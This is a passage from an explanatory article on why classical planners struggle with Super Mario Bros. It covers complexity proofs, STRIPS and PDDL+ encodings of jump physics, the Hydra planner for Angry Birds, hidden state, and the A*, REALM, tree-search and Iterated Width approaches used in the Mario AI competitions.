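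This method takes polynomial time, but it would be far too slow for actual play. The game tracks positions to a sixteenth of a pixel, so one object on a screen of 256 by 256 pixels has about 16.8 million possible positions. The game allows up to six objects at once, and six objects have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations of positions, though most would never occur in play.

The difficulty also depends on how the level file is written. Demaine and colleagues proved that if a compressed file can store a row of a billion identical blocks as one block and a number, finishing a series of levels is NP-hard, even on the normal screen. In their proof, Mario can either walk through each stretch of a level and collect its coins or take a pipe past it to save time. He needs enough coins to buy extra lives for later levels, but he has to finish before time runs out. Choosing the best stretches is a version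 of the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. That problem is hard only when the numbers are enormous.

### Why this doesn't explain the gap

General STRIPS planning and generalised Super Mario Bros. are both PSPACE-complete, so their worst-case complexity can't explain why planners do better on their usual problems than on Mario. PSPACE-completeness is also a very coarse measure of difficulty. *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2011) showed that planning stays in the same class even if working out the effect of a single action is PSPACE-complete. It also noted that most planning benchmarks are NP-complete or easier, and that many planners handle them well. FF quickly found a 50-block plan six years after the 1994 results that Bylander had called "not encouraging for domain-independent planning".

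Published Mario levels are not worst cases either. Nintendo's designers made them for people to finish, and people can't solve 3-SAT puzzles with hundreds of variables while playing. Popular Science noted in its coverage of the PSPACE result that none of the commercial levels is necessarily that hard.

The proofs limit what any program can achieve, whether it plans, learns or does both. If the game stores the state of the whole level, no method can solve every level in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE, where P is the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. *Carrying is Hard*, a 2026 paper on two other puzzle games, says that P and PSPACE are widely believed to differ, but nobody has proved it. The undecidability results don't depend on any unproved assumption.

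Because STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete, a program can translate any problem in PSPACE into STRIPS in polynomial time. In principle, STRIPS can therefore represent every generalised Super Mario Bros. level, provided that the number of enemies is limited. But a translation based on Bylander's proof would have operators for the steps of a computer running the game, and its facts would describe memory cells instead of platforms and enemies. An estimate like FF's would probably give little guidance on such a problem.

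## Why do continuous motion and hidden state trouble a classical planner?

A STRIPS file can in principle represent a Mario level, but someone has to write the level as facts and operators that a planner can search. Even a single jump is awkward to write this way, because Mario's position changes at every step by an amount that depends on his speed, which itself changes. He may also have to jump before he can see where he will land.

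### One jump, tick by tick

medovina's *MarioAI 0.4*, a version of Infinite Mario Bros. for people who write programs to play it, documents the game's physics in a few lines of pseudocode. The game advances in ticks, 24 a second, and does the following at each one:

1. If Mario is on the ground and the player presses jump, his upward speed becomes 13.3 pixels per tick. While the player keeps holding the button, the game resets the speed at every tick, first to 13.3 and then to 11.4, 9.5 and so on down to 1.9.
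2. If the player holds left or right, Mario's sideways speed changes by 0.6, or by 1.2 if he is sprinting.
3. Mario moves by his current speed in each direction.
4. Friction multiplies his sideways speed by 0.89 and his vertical speed by 0.85.
5. If he is in the air, gravity takes 3 off his upward speed.

Suppose that Mario starts from a standstill and the player holds right throughout.

| Tick | Pixels to the right | Height if the player holds jump | Height if the player lets go after tick 1 |
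|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 26.6 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 38.0 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 47.5 | 26.1 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 55.1 | 23.5 |

The longer jump reaches 66.5 pixels at tick 8. By tick 5, the shorter one is on its way down.

### Writing the jump as operators

The direct approach in STRIPS uses one fact for each value, such as X(812.4) or Height(26.1). Rounding everything to a tenth of a pixel gives a level of 4,096 by 240 pixels 40,960 horizontal positions and 2,400 heights. Sideways speed has 219 possible values, from 10.9 leftwards to 10.9 rightwards, and vertical speed has 334, from 13.3 upwards to 20 downwards. The total is only about 44,000 facts.

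The main problem is the operators. STRIPS has no arithmetic, so an operator cannot add the speed to the position. The planner therefore needs a separate operator for every combination of position and speed, and there are about 7 trillion of those for each of the 12 button combinations. Splitting each tick into a sideways step and a vertical step reduces the total to about 10 million operators, not counting any needed for walls or enemies.

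Rounding also changes how Mario moves. Without sprinting, his top speed is about 5.45 pixels per tick. Rounding his speed to the nearest tenth after applying friction caps it at 5.1, and a 17-tick jump at that speed lands 6 pixels short.

Everything in the original console game changes in discrete steps. According to SMBPedia's *Vertical Movement*, a jump from a standstill begins at 4 pixels per frame, and each frame gravity reduces that speed by 32/256 of a pixel per frame while Mario is rising and the player holds the jump button. When the player lets go or Mario starts to fall, gravity increases to 112/256. Data Crystal's *Super Mario Bros./Notes* says the console adds gravity to a byte that holds the fractional part of the speed. Each time that byte overflows, which happens every eight frames at the lower gravity, the speed changes by a whole pixel per frame.

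The console has 2 kilobytes of working memory, so 16,384 true-or-false facts could describe everything in it. But the game is still effectively continuous for a planner. Two routes to the same ledge will usually leave Mario a fraction of a pixel apart, so the planner treats the two positions as different states and searches onwards from both.

The author could instead write one operator for the whole jump, JumpTo(p, q):

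- Preconditions: On(Mario, p), Reachable(p, q)
- Delete list: On(Mario, p)
- Add list: On(Mario, q)

This looks much like moving a block, and a planner such as FF could easily chain dozens of these jumps. But Reachable(p, q) now summarizes all the physics. In medovina's figures, the shortest jump at running speed covers 55 pixels and the longest at a sprint covers 185, so whether Mario can reach a platform depends on his speed at the edge. Someone has to work this out for each pair of platforms, and another program has to press the buttons. Fikes and Nilsson similarly kept the operator for pushing an object separate from the routine that drove the robot's motors.

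### A relaxed Mario cannot die

FF's estimate works badly here because it ignores delete lists. Suppose every action requires the fact Alive, and falling into a gap deletes it. In the relaxed problem Alive stays true, so Mario can fall into the gap, die and still reach the flagpole. Time can't run out either, because the fact that 200 units remain stays true after he has used them. The estimate is therefore the same for a level with a gap as for one without.

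The planner detects Mario's death only after it happens, because no action is then possible. If a jump makes death unavoidable, the planner may still have to search every combination of buttons he could press on the way down before it rejects that jump.

In the three-block puzzle, the same simplification made the estimate one move too low in some states. In Mario it removes most of what makes the level difficult, and the estimate becomes little better than the distance to the flagpole.

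### Planning with numbers

Numeric planning adds variables that hold numbers, so a single operator can increase Mario's position by his speed, replacing the millions of separate versions. The planner still needs to estimate how far each state is from the goal. *Subgoaling Relaxation-based Heuristics for Numeric Planning with Infinite Actions* (2025) notes that one family of estimates is particularly effective when every condition is linear and every action adds a constant, as when a lorry takes on 10 litres of fuel. A jump doesn't fit this description because the speed it adds to Mario's position is itself changing.

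One way to extend the delete relaxation to numbers is to keep a range of possible values for each variable and only widen it. Once the range for Mario's upward speed includes 13.3 pixels per tick, that value stays in the range. After ten ticks the relaxed Mario could be 133 pixels up, twice as high as he can really jump, so platforms far out of reach appear reachable.

Numbers also make planning undecidable in general, as Malte Helmert proved in 2002. *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) summarises the argument, which resembles the proof about Mario levels that use Goombas as counters. A planning problem can represent a simple program by using a numeric variable for each number the program stores and ordinary facts for its current line. A plan then exists only if the program stops.

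In *Planning over Integers*, Gnad, Helmert and colleagues (2023) proved that planning is undecidable with just two numeric variables and one ordinary variable, even if actions only add constants and each condition involves only one number. They illustrated this with a rule studied by Lothar Collatz, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Starting from 6, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Gnad and colleagues wrote a planning problem that has a plan exactly when the sequence reaches 1, and whether it does is undecidable for a generalised version of the rule. Helal and Lakemeyer showed that with two numeric variables and no ordinary variable, some method can settle every case.

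The undecidability proofs rely on numbers that can grow without limit. Mario's position, speed and remaining time all have limits, so undecidability doesn't stop a planner from handling an ordinary jump.

### A world that moves without the player

In classical planning, nothing changes unless the planner acts, but a Goomba keeps walking whether or not Mario does anything. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (Fox and Long, 2011; first published in 2006) introduces PDDL+, which extends PDDL to cover such cases. It adds processes, which change numbers over time, and events, which happen at an instant. In one of the paper's examples, a Mars lander must schedule its observations around its battery. Daybreak is an event, and the battery draining is a process.

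The planner chooses its actions, but it has no choice about processes and events, which take effect as soon as their conditions hold. Ignoring friction, part of a Mario jump might look like this:

```
(:process fly
 :parameters ()
 :precondition (in-air)
 :effect (and (increase (height) (* #t (upward-speed)))
              (decrease (upward-speed) (* #t (gravity)))))

(:event fall-into-gap
 :parameters ()
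 :precondition (and (alive) (over-gap) (< (height) 0))
 :effect (not (alive)))
```

The symbol #t stands for elapsed time. An action starts the jump, the process moves Mario through the air, and an event ends the jump when he lands on a platform or falls into a gap.

Many PDDL+ planners divide time into equal steps. *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* (2026) defines the language this way, with the planner adding up the contributions of all active processes at each step. Fox and Long argued against such approximations for problems like running an oil refinery, where a 1% loss of efficiency could cost a quarter of a million dollars a day. Their objection has less force in Mario because the game also advances in steps, so a planner that uses the same steps loses no accuracy. But a level takes many steps. Even at a constant sprint, Mario needs about 376 to cross a level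 of 4,096 pixels, and the player can change buttons at any of them.

### Angry Birds as a test

Among physics games, PDDL+ planners have been tested most fully on Angry Birds. The player launches birds from a slingshot at pigs, which often shelter inside block structures. *Playing Angry Birds with a Domain-Independent PDDL+ Planner* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2021) presented Hydra, a program that plays the game by planning. *Heuristic Search For Physics-Based Problems* (Piotrowski, Sher and colleagues, 2023) described a later version in more detail.

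The game gives Hydra a list of labelled objects and their positions. Hydra adds background knowledge, such as the mass of each bird, and writes a PDDL+ problem. The model has one action (releasing a bird), three processes and 17 kinds of event. The launch speed is always the maximum, and one process steadily raises the angle of the slingshot, so the planner only has to choose when to release the bird. Another process moves the bird through the air, and events handle collisions, explosions and collapsing structures. PDDL+ has no sine or cosine, so the model approximates them with a formula.

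Piotrowski and colleagues left out much of the game to keep the search manageable:

- The birds have no special powers.
- Blocks don't tumble or knock into one another. If a block loses its support, the model simply puts it on the ground and reduces its strength.
- A bird disappears after three bounces.
- The goal is to kill at least one pig with the next bird, not to clear the whole level.

If Hydra finds no plan within 30 seconds, it fires straight at a random pig. After each shot it reads the new positions from the game and plans again.

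The 2023 tests used 200 simple levels with one or two birds and few objects, and 25 complex levels with more than 50 objects. DataLab and Eagle's Wing, both former champions of the annual Angry Birds competition, choose from a handful of fixed strategies. The baseline program, from the competition's organisers at the Australian National University (ANU), aims at a random pig and ignores everything else.

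| Program | Simple levels passed (of 200) | Complex levels passed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Hydra, breadth-first search | 154 | 4 |
| Hydra, estimated flight time to the nearest pig | 182 | 4 |
| Hydra, priority to birds on course for a pig or explosives | 182 | 9 |
| DataLab | 72 | 16 |
| Eagle's Wing | 55 | 15 |
| ANU baseline | 47 | 17 |

Even breadth-first search, which uses no estimate, passed more than twice as many simple levels as either champion. An accurate model of the bird's flight evidently helped a great deal on levels that needed a precise shot. The comparison is a little unfair to the champions because they were designed for levels made by people, and these were generated by a program.

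On the complex levels, every version of Hydra did worse than the program that shoots at randomly chosen pigs. The planner must check which events have occurred after each step, and a complex level can have 13,772 possible events, compared with at most 220 in a simple one. Its speed fell from as many as 1,610 states a second to 36. The best version also relied on guidance that Piotrowski and colleagues wrote specifically for Angry Birds.

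The 2021 version solved 44 of 100 generated levels, compared with 26 for DataLab and 16 for Eagle's Wing. The paper also quotes a published baseline of 49, which it describes as the average of those two programs and a simple third one. That figure must come from different runs, because with these scores the third program would have to solve 105 of the 100 levels to bring the average to 49.

Mario is harder for this kind of planner because Angry Birds waits while Hydra plans, requires only one decision per bird, and shows the whole level from the start. Hydra also gets considerable help from the list of objects, whereas *DeepPHY* (2025), a benchmark for AI models that take both images and text, supplies only screenshots for its 34 Angry Birds levels.

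A planner with a simulator can also handle continuous values without anyone writing out the physics. *Boundary Extension Features for Width-Based Planning with Simulators on Continuous-State Domains* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, Ramirez and Lipovetzky, 2020) presents a planner that determines during the search which differences between states to consider. On a standard set of control tasks, it used much less computation than deep reinforcement learning to find policies that were as good.

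### What one frame hides

A single frame doesn't show Mario's speed. In the jumps tabulated above, he is 26.6 pixels up at tick 2 if the player is holding the button, and 26.1 pixels up at tick 4 if the player has let go. The two frames would look almost identical, but in the first he can rise another 40 pixels, while in the second he is about to fall.

The game's hidden state also includes timers for cannons, for hammer throwing and for the return of the Spiny-throwing Lakitu, all listed as variables in doppelganger and McFadden's *SuperMarioBros Disassembly*, a readable version of the console game's code. In Super Mario Bros. 3, even the fraction of a pixel left over at the end of one level carries into the next, according to TASVideos' *Speed & Pixel Position Mechanics*.

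Some of the hidden state is easy to recover. Comparing two frames gives Mario's speed, and after a cannon fires, a program can count the frames until the next shot. Charles University's *MarioAI 0.4 API* supplies his speed directly, along with whether he can jump and how much time is left.

A planner can't use memory to fill in parts of the level that Mario hasn't reached yet. In MarioAI, a program receives a 19-by-19 grid of tiles centred on him, which extends about 150 pixels ahead. His longest jump, at full sprint, covers 185 pixels, so he can land beyond the edge of the grid.

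### Planning for every possibility

A planner can handle missing information by tracking a belief state, the set of all states that fit what it has observed so far. If each of the 20 columns beyond the edge of the view could be ground or gap, that set contains about a million possible levels. A safe plan has to work in all of them or include branches for what Mario might see on the way.

When some of the state is hidden, the planner has to search through belief states, which are sets of states the world might be in, and there are far more of these than single states. Three blocks have 13 arrangements but 8,191 belief states (2¹³ − 1). Twenty true-or-false facts give about a million states, and so roughly 2 to the power of a million belief states.

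A belief state can also record how likely each possibility is. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It requires the probability of each result of an action, and the probability of each observation in each state. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new probability of state *s′* is

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, and the first factor gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. Suppose that 30% of unseen stretches contain a gap, and that coins hang over 60% of stretches with a gap and 20% of stretches without one. If coins appear at the edge of the screen, the probability of a gap rises from 30% to 56%.

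Hidden information makes the worst cases harder too. The two main papers on this are in the reading list of ICAPS's *Tutorial on Planning and Complexity* (2006). Patrik Haslum and Peter Jonsson showed in 1999 that if the planner doesn't know the start state and can observe nothing, deciding whether a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, which means the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In 2004, Jussi Rintanen proved that with partial observations and actions whose results are uncertain, the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, which means the time required can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem.

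Planning with continuous motion and planning with hidden state are both provably harder than classical planning. When the whole level is visible, Mario is no harder in the worst case than general STRIPS planning, so hidden state is a more serious difference between Mario and the blocks world than any difference in the earlier comparisons.

### Guess, act and plan again

The common remedy is replanning. The program fills in what it can't see with a guess, such as solid ground beyond the edge of the screen, and plans as if the guess were true. It carries out the first part of the plan, then observes the game again. If the new observation contradicts the guess, it makes a new plan from its current state. The program can therefore use an ordinary planner without belief states.

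Replanning suits the blocks world because any mistaken move can be undone. It can also work in Mario if the planner is fast enough. When Mario begins his longest jump, the landing place is out of view, but it appears after about four ticks. That leaves about 13 ticks, or half a second, in which the player can still steer him in mid-air. A planner that used all of Hydra's 30-second limit would finish long after he had fallen into the gap.

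Speed doesn't help if the guess has already led to a dead end. On the competition levels that fork, Mario may follow the wrong path to its end and lose time walking back. If he has dropped from a ledge too high to climb, he can't go back. A planner that treats its guess as fact also has no reason to stop and look first, because looking brings it no closer to the goal.

Replanning also fails if the model itself is wrong. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) points out that replanning usually assumes the model is correct and that failures come from missing or noisy information. If gravity is stronger than the model predicts, Mario lands short, and a new plan from the same model makes him land short again.

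Mohan and colleagues extended Hydra to repair its model. When what happens differs from what Hydra predicted, it searches for a change to the PDDL+ model that would explain the difference. They tested this on Angry Birds, a pole-balancing task and a Minecraft task, and found that Hydra adapted to some kinds of change after only a few attempts. Because the model consists of separate parts, Hydra can change how the model treats gravity without altering the rules for collisions.

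A language model can also make the repair. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) prompts a language model to extend the PDDL files as the player observes more, and to write new files from the point of failure when a plan fails. If the problem can't be solved with the information available, the language model may propose a subgoal or name what is missing, which gives the planner a goal for exploration.

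## How well does search play Mario when given the game's simulator?

In August 2009, 15 programs competed at playing Infinite Mario Bros. on 40 levels from the game's level generator. One of them, written by Robin Baumgarten of Imperial College London, finished every level. It tried out button presses in its own copy of the game engine before choosing one for the real Mario, rather than planning from a description of the game as facts and operators.

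### The 2009 competition

The organisers scored each program by how far Mario got. The game had no randomness, so a program with an accurate copy of the engine could predict exactly what each button press would do. Some entrants used learning methods instead of search, including neural networks and evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best of many candidate programs and alter them at random. Togelius and colleagues report that none of these performed "remotely as well" as the programs that searched.

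About two weeks before the first deadline, Baumgarten (2009) shared a recording of the program in a forum post, *My entry (Video)*, with a red line showing Mario's planned path. One reader, who had downloaded the competition software an hour earlier, replied that he was quitting. Togelius later told Business Insider (*Watch a simple bot destroy 'Super Mario Bros'*) that the organisers had been "a bit dismayed" because they hadn't expected anyone to solve the problem so easily.

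The video also reminded Togelius that he had forgotten to set a time limit. It was too late for a strict one, so he ruled that programs must at least keep up with the game, which advances every 40 milliseconds. Baumgarten's program was still slightly too slow then. Another entrant asked how fast the organisers' computer was, since a program that keeps up on one machine may fall behind on another. The limit allows much less time than most planners get. Hydra, for example, could spend 30 seconds on one Angry Birds shot, which is enough for 750 decisions in Mario.

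### How the winning program worked

Baumgarten's program uses A*, a search method that Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published in 1968, three years before Fikes and Nilsson described STRIPS. A* keeps a queue of states to explore, ranks each by the cost of reaching it plus an estimate of the remaining cost, and always explores the state with the lowest total next. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete path it finds has the lowest cost.

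In the original code, which survives as Baumgarten's *mario-astar-robinbaumgarten*, each node of the search holds an action and a copy of the game world. Schäfer reconstructed the program for a bachelor's thesis, at first without the source code, and later confirmed the main ideas against the original. In the reconstruction, the search runs as follows:

1. Start from the current state of the game. For each of the 12 button combinations, use a short formula to predict Mario's position and speed one frame later, and add the result to the queue.
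2. Take the most promising entry from the queue and run the copied engine for one frame with those buttons.
3. Work out the estimate again from the true result. If it is worse than predicted, return the entry to the queue with its new value.
4. Otherwise, add the 12 possible next moves to the queue and go back to step 2.
5. When time runs out, return the best path found so far, even if it stops in the middle of the level.

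The formula in step 1 saves time because running the engine is the slowest part of the search. Most entries never reach the front of the queue, so the program never simulates them.

The estimate is the time Mario would need to reach the right edge of the screen if he sprinted all the way with nothing in front of him. Distance alone would be misleading, because a Mario who is standing still needs time to accelerate. Schäfer measured a top speed of about 10.9 pixels per frame, and found that starting from rest costs Mario about 88 pixels compared with starting at full speed. The estimate is

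(100,000 − x − d) / 9.71

where x is Mario's position and d is the distance he would cover in the next 1,000 frames. The 100,000 stands for an edge far beyond the end of any level. It adds the same amount to every state, so it doesn't affect the ranking. With this formula, a Mario at full speed ranks ahead of one who is standing still 80 pixels further on.

Two penalties modify the estimate. The first, for injury, starts at 100,000 if Mario loses a size and 500,000 if he dies, and shrinks the further ahead the injury lies. So if every path the program has found ends badly, it takes the one on which Mario lasts longest, and a later search may find a way out.

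The second penalty applies to states that are nearly the same, such as those that differ by a fraction of a pixel. The program adds 1,500 to a state's estimate if it has already explored another state less than 2 pixels away in each direction and less than 5 frames apart in time. Running the whole length of a level improves the estimate by only about 320, so the program ranks a near-duplicate behind practically every new state in which Mario is unhurt. It may miss a path that depends on a single pixel, but it avoids exploring thousands of almost identical jumps.

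The ranking in Schäfer's pseudocode uses the estimate and the penalties but omits the usual A* term for the cost so far. Strictly speaking, this makes the reconstruction a greedy search, which isn't guaranteed to find the fastest route. Such a guarantee would be of little use here because the program usually has to act before it has found a complete path.

To choose a partial path, the program keeps track of the state with the best estimate and the state furthest to the right. It normally heads for the state with the best estimate, but switches to the other if that is much further right. Every second frame, it discards the whole search and replans from Mario's actual position.

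Counting the possible button sequences gives a sense of how much work the estimate saves. The middle of the competition's 22-cell grid is 176 pixels from its edge, a distance Mario covers in about 16 frames at full speed. Those frames allow 12¹⁶ button sequences, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁷, and the program has a fraction of a second to find a good one. It can do so because holding right and sprint is usually correct, so the search only has to work out when to do something else.

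Baumgarten's estimate doesn't account for gaps and enemies much better than FF's would. The program's advantage is that its copy of the game engine shows within a few frames that Mario has run into a Goomba, which was enough on the 2009 levels.

### What Baumgarten supplied

Baumgarten's program used no learning. He told another entrant that it needed a physics simulation with the same friction and acceleration as the real game, and that it "would get into trouble" if somebody changed how the enemies behaved. He added that learning algorithms were better suited to such changes.

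The program also needed exact positions, because the grid in the competition's interface was too coarse to steer Mario between enemies. Baumgarten at first altered the software to read the enemies' coordinates, and the organisers then agreed to make them available to everyone. The program calculated speeds by comparing positions in successive frames.

Finally, Baumgarten supplied the knowledge that Mario should go right, and the whole search depends on it. Unlike FF's estimate, the estimate based on this knowledge works only for a single game. The penalties are also specific to Mario, and Schäfer suspects that Baumgarten found part of the formula by experiment.

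### Dead ends, and a program that set its own targets

None of the 2009 programs could handle levels in which Mario had to turn back, so the organisers added forks with blocked branches in 2010. They called these branches dead ends. In planning, a dead end is a state from which the goal can't be reached, but Mario can usually walk out of a blocked branch if he has enough time.

Baumgarten's method handles dead ends badly because walking back makes the estimate worse. Suppose Mario has reached a wall and the route forward starts 320 pixels behind him. A state there scores about 33 frames worse than one at the wall, so the program first explores every way of jumping and moving around near the wall. The penalty for near-duplicates doesn't prevent this, because standing in the same place five frames later counts as a new state. The program runs out of time, takes the best partial path, which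 ends at the wall, and soon starts again from almost the same position.

With unlimited time, A* would find the way out. Togelius and colleagues write that in practice, the number of possible paths grows so quickly that the search runs out of time. Every program that relied only on search did worse in 2010, and none of the nine entries cleared every level.

The winner was REALM, an agent based on evolved rules (Bojarski and Congdon, 2010). The rules set where Mario should go next, and A* finds the button presses that will get him there. Because the target can be anywhere nearby, the search no longer has to treat every step to the left as a step in the wrong direction.

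According to a TU Berlin wiki article, REALM checks Mario's size and six yes-or-no conditions. It then picks the best match from 20 rules and carries out one of four general actions, each of which sets a target position. A* searches for a path using one grid of obstacles and another of enemies. It treats the enemies as stationary because predicting their movements would take too long, so REALM plans no further ahead than the length of a jump before it checks the game again.

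Bojarski and Congdon wrote some rule sets by hand and generated others with an evolutionary algorithm. The evolved rules soon did better. According to TU Berlin's article, the algorithm ran for 1,000 generations and tested the rules on 12 levels in each generation. It scored them on how far Mario got, whether he finished or died, his size at the end and the time left. Most of the improvement came in the early generations. After that, much of REALM's strength came from improvements to its four hand-written actions.

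In tests by REALM's developers, the A* agent played considerably better than REALM on levels without dead ends, and REALM timed its jumps less precisely. REALM won because choosing a sensible target mattered more in the new levels than jumping perfectly. Systems in which a planner chooses among learned skills divide the work similarly.

In 2010 the organisers also ran a contest for learning programs. Each program could practise a level 10,000 times before a single scored attempt. REALM won again, against three other entries, with a version that kept evolving its rules during practice. Too few people entered either contest in 2011 or 2012 for an official result. In their review of the competitions, the organisers still described REALM as the state of the art.

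### Monte Carlo tree search

A* depends on a good estimate, and for many games nobody knows how to write one. Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom developed in 2006 for the board game Go, judges a state by playing on from it at random and recording what happens. Each round has four steps:

1. Follow the most promising moves through the part of the tree already explored.
2. Add new states at the end of that path.
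3. Play random moves from one of them.
4. Use the result to update the average score of every state on the path.

The first step has to balance moves that have scored well against moves the program has hardly tried. The usual rule chooses the move j with the highest value of

average score + C × √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

where n is the total number of expansions so far, nⱼ is the number of times the program has tried the move, and C controls how much it explores. The Mario version uses C = 0.25. After 1,000 expansions, a move with 10 tries gets a bonus of 0.29, while one with 500 tries gets 0.04.

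Togelius (2014) suspected that this method would struggle with Mario. In Go, each move matters and the game ends after a limited number of turns, even if both sides play at random. In Mario, an action lasting one frame changes very little, and random button presses rarely complete a level. Emil Juul Jacobsen and Rasmus Greve tried the method on Mario for their bachelor's thesis, reusing Baumgarten's copy of the engine.

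The random play had to stop after about six actions, and Mario was scored on the distance covered. In Schäfer's account, finishing the level scores 1, dying scores 0 and standing still scores 0.5. Moving right raises the score towards 1, and moving left lowers it towards 0.

The first version of the program rarely looked more than five steps ahead, which is less than four tiles at full speed. It was also, in Togelius's words, "somewhat cowardly", and Mario hesitated in front of pipes and cannons. Togelius attributed the hesitation to averaging the scores of a move's possible continuations. If a jump has one continuation that kills Mario, scoring 0, and another that scores 0.95, the average is 0.475, so standing still looks better even though the program could choose the good continuation.

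Jacobsen and Greve tested five changes:

- **Mixing in the best result.** A state's score becomes a blend of the average and its best continuation. With 20% weight on the best, the jump in the example scores 0.57 and beats standing still.
- **Longer actions.** The program holds each button combination for several frames, except near enemies. It sees further ahead but plays little better.
- **Partial expansion.** The program can follow one promising move further before it has tried all the alternatives.
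- **Weighted choice.** It tries buttons that have done well on average more often.
- **Hole detection.** It gives Mario a negative score as soon as he is inside a hole, instead of waiting until he reaches the bottom.

Several combinations of these changes played as well as A*, and tree search still did well without hole detection, the only change that used knowledge specific to the game. Longer actions often made the other changes less effective. Matching A* on these levels wasn't much of an advance because the levels were simple and A* already played them almost perfectly.

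The researchers then put some randomness back by giving each button press a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one. A*'s performance fell by about two thirds. Tree search also got worse, but it did considerably better than A*. Baumgarten's A* program always sprinted and jumped from platforms at the last possible pixel, so one wrong input could drop Mario into a gap. At this level of noise, the chance of 16 frames passing without a random input is about 3%. Tree search evaluates routes using random play, which already includes many such mistakes, so it gives low scores to routes where a small error is fatal.

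A* therefore succeeded in 2009 partly because the organisers had removed randomness. Classical planners also assume there is no randomness, so their plans would be just as fragile if there were any.

### A second test on 100 levels

Schäfer compared the two methods again in 2025, using a newer version of the competition software that comes with a simulator. Of the 100 levels, 50 came from a generator like the one in the early competitions, 15 were reconstructions of Nintendo's own levels, and 35 came from a generator whose levels resemble Nintendo's. Each program played every level five times and had to average no more than 40 milliseconds per decision.

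The levels were about 3,100 pixels long. The table shows the average distance Mario covered.

| Program | All levels | Competition style | Nintendo style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A*, reconstructed from 2009 | 2,545 | 2,563 | 2,528 |
| A* with hole detection | 2,795 | 2,901 | 2,689 |
| Basic tree search | 2,696 | 2,896 | 2,495 |
| Tree search with hole detection | 2,868 | 3,050 | 2,686 |
| Tree search with mixed scores | 2,630 | 2,826 | 2,434 |
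| Tree search with four of the 2014 changes | 294 | 424 | 165 |

Schäfer's hole detection works differently from the 2014 version. The program may search through states in which Mario is above a gap, but it never chooses one as the end of a partial path. Mario therefore doesn't set off on a jump until the program has found somewhere for him to land. This increased the average distance for A* by almost 10%. Mario still fell sometimes because he reached the edge of a gap too fast to stop.

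The best tree search got 2.6% further than the best A*, which is too little to settle which method is better. On the competition-style levels, tree search led by about 5% and finished all 50 in one of its five runs. On the Nintendo-style levels, the two did almost equally well. These averages also don't show how the programs failed. Over ten levels, a program that finishes nine and dies at the start of the tenth gets the same score as one that dies nine tenths of the way through every level.

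Both programs had trouble with levels that required Mario to turn back. Some attempts ran out of time, but only on the Nintendo-style levels. Tree search has the same weakness as A* because it also scores standing still higher than moving left. In the reconstruction of one Nintendo level, Mario repeatedly got stuck in front of a pipe until an enemy hit him, or reached the last obstacle and couldn't get past it. Schäfer suggests choosing intermediate targets, as REALM did, but warns that this requires a lot of knowledge about the game.

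The last row of the table is hard to interpret because this combination was among the strongest in 2014, but in Schäfer's test Mario barely left the start. The original paper did not give the weights for choosing buttons, so Schäfer had to guess them. Partial expansion also slowed the program down and, with the published settings, made it spend too much time on shallow parts of the tree. Schäfer acknowledges that the reconstruction may not match the original. But Schäfer's basic tree search looked much further ahead than the 2014 version, perhaps because it ran on a faster computer.

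The A* result is also somewhat uncertain. Baumgarten's program cleared all 40 levels in 2009, but the reconstruction covered only 82% of the distance on levels that were meant to be similar. Either the reconstruction is weaker, or the newer levels, whose settings vary at random, are harder. The failures in front of walls are more reliable evidence than the exact scores, because the organisers saw A* programs fail the same way in 2010.

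### How this differs from a PDDL planner

These programs show that search with an exact simulator can control Mario frame by frame in real time, at least when the route leads steadily to the right. The number of possible button sequences therefore doesn't by itself make the game too hard for search. But the programs don't show that a blocks-world planner can control Mario this way.

| | FF in the blocks world | Baumgarten's program in Mario |
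|---|---|---|
| Model | Operators written by a person | A copy of the game engine |
| Current state | A list of facts | Exact positions of Mario, enemies and tiles |
| Guidance | Calculated from the operators | An estimate written for this game |
| Time to plan | As long as the user allows | 40 milliseconds per decision |

FF and Baumgarten's program both search forward, but they differ most in where their guidance comes from. To make FF build a different tower, a person edits the goal in the problem file, and FF works out a new estimate. If the task in Mario were to collect every coin, Baumgarten's program would still run to the right and leave most of them behind. The simulator would correctly predict what happens when Mario touches a coin, but somebody would have to write a new estimate to direct the search toward coins. Researchers who search Atari games through an emulator face this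 problem in dozens of games, because each has a different goal.

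## Can one planner play many games without being told their rules?

Iterated Width (IW), a search method from classical planning, has played dozens of video games without a description of their rules or an estimate written for each game. It needs a simulator and a list of variables that describe each state, such as the position of a block or the contents of a byte of memory. It decides which states to explore by checking whether they contain anything new, rather than by estimating the distance to a goal. Baumgarten's Mario program also searched in a simulator, but it used an estimate that assumed the goal was always to the right.

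### Discarding states with nothing new

Nir Lipovetzky and Hector Geffner introduced IW in 2012. Its simplest version, IW(1), is a breadth-first search, which tries every single action, then every sequence of two, and so on. IW(1) records every value that each variable has taken. It discards any state that gives no variable a new value and never explores what could follow. IW(2) applies the same test to pairs, so it also keeps a state if two values occur together for the first time. The full method runs IW(1), then IW(2) and so on, until it finds a plan or runs out of time.

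*Hierarchical Width-Based Planning and Learning* (Junyent, Gómez and Jonsson, 2021) gives the example of a player who must walk along a corridor, pick up a key and return to open a door at the start. Suppose the corridor has three squares, numbered 0 to 2, and the player picks up the key on reaching square 2. The two variables are the player's position and whether the player has the key.

| State | IW(1) | IW(2) |
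|---|---|---|
| Square 0, no key (start) | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Square 1, no key | Keeps it, as square 1 is new | Keeps it |
| Square 2, key | Keeps it, as square 2 and the key are new | Keeps it |
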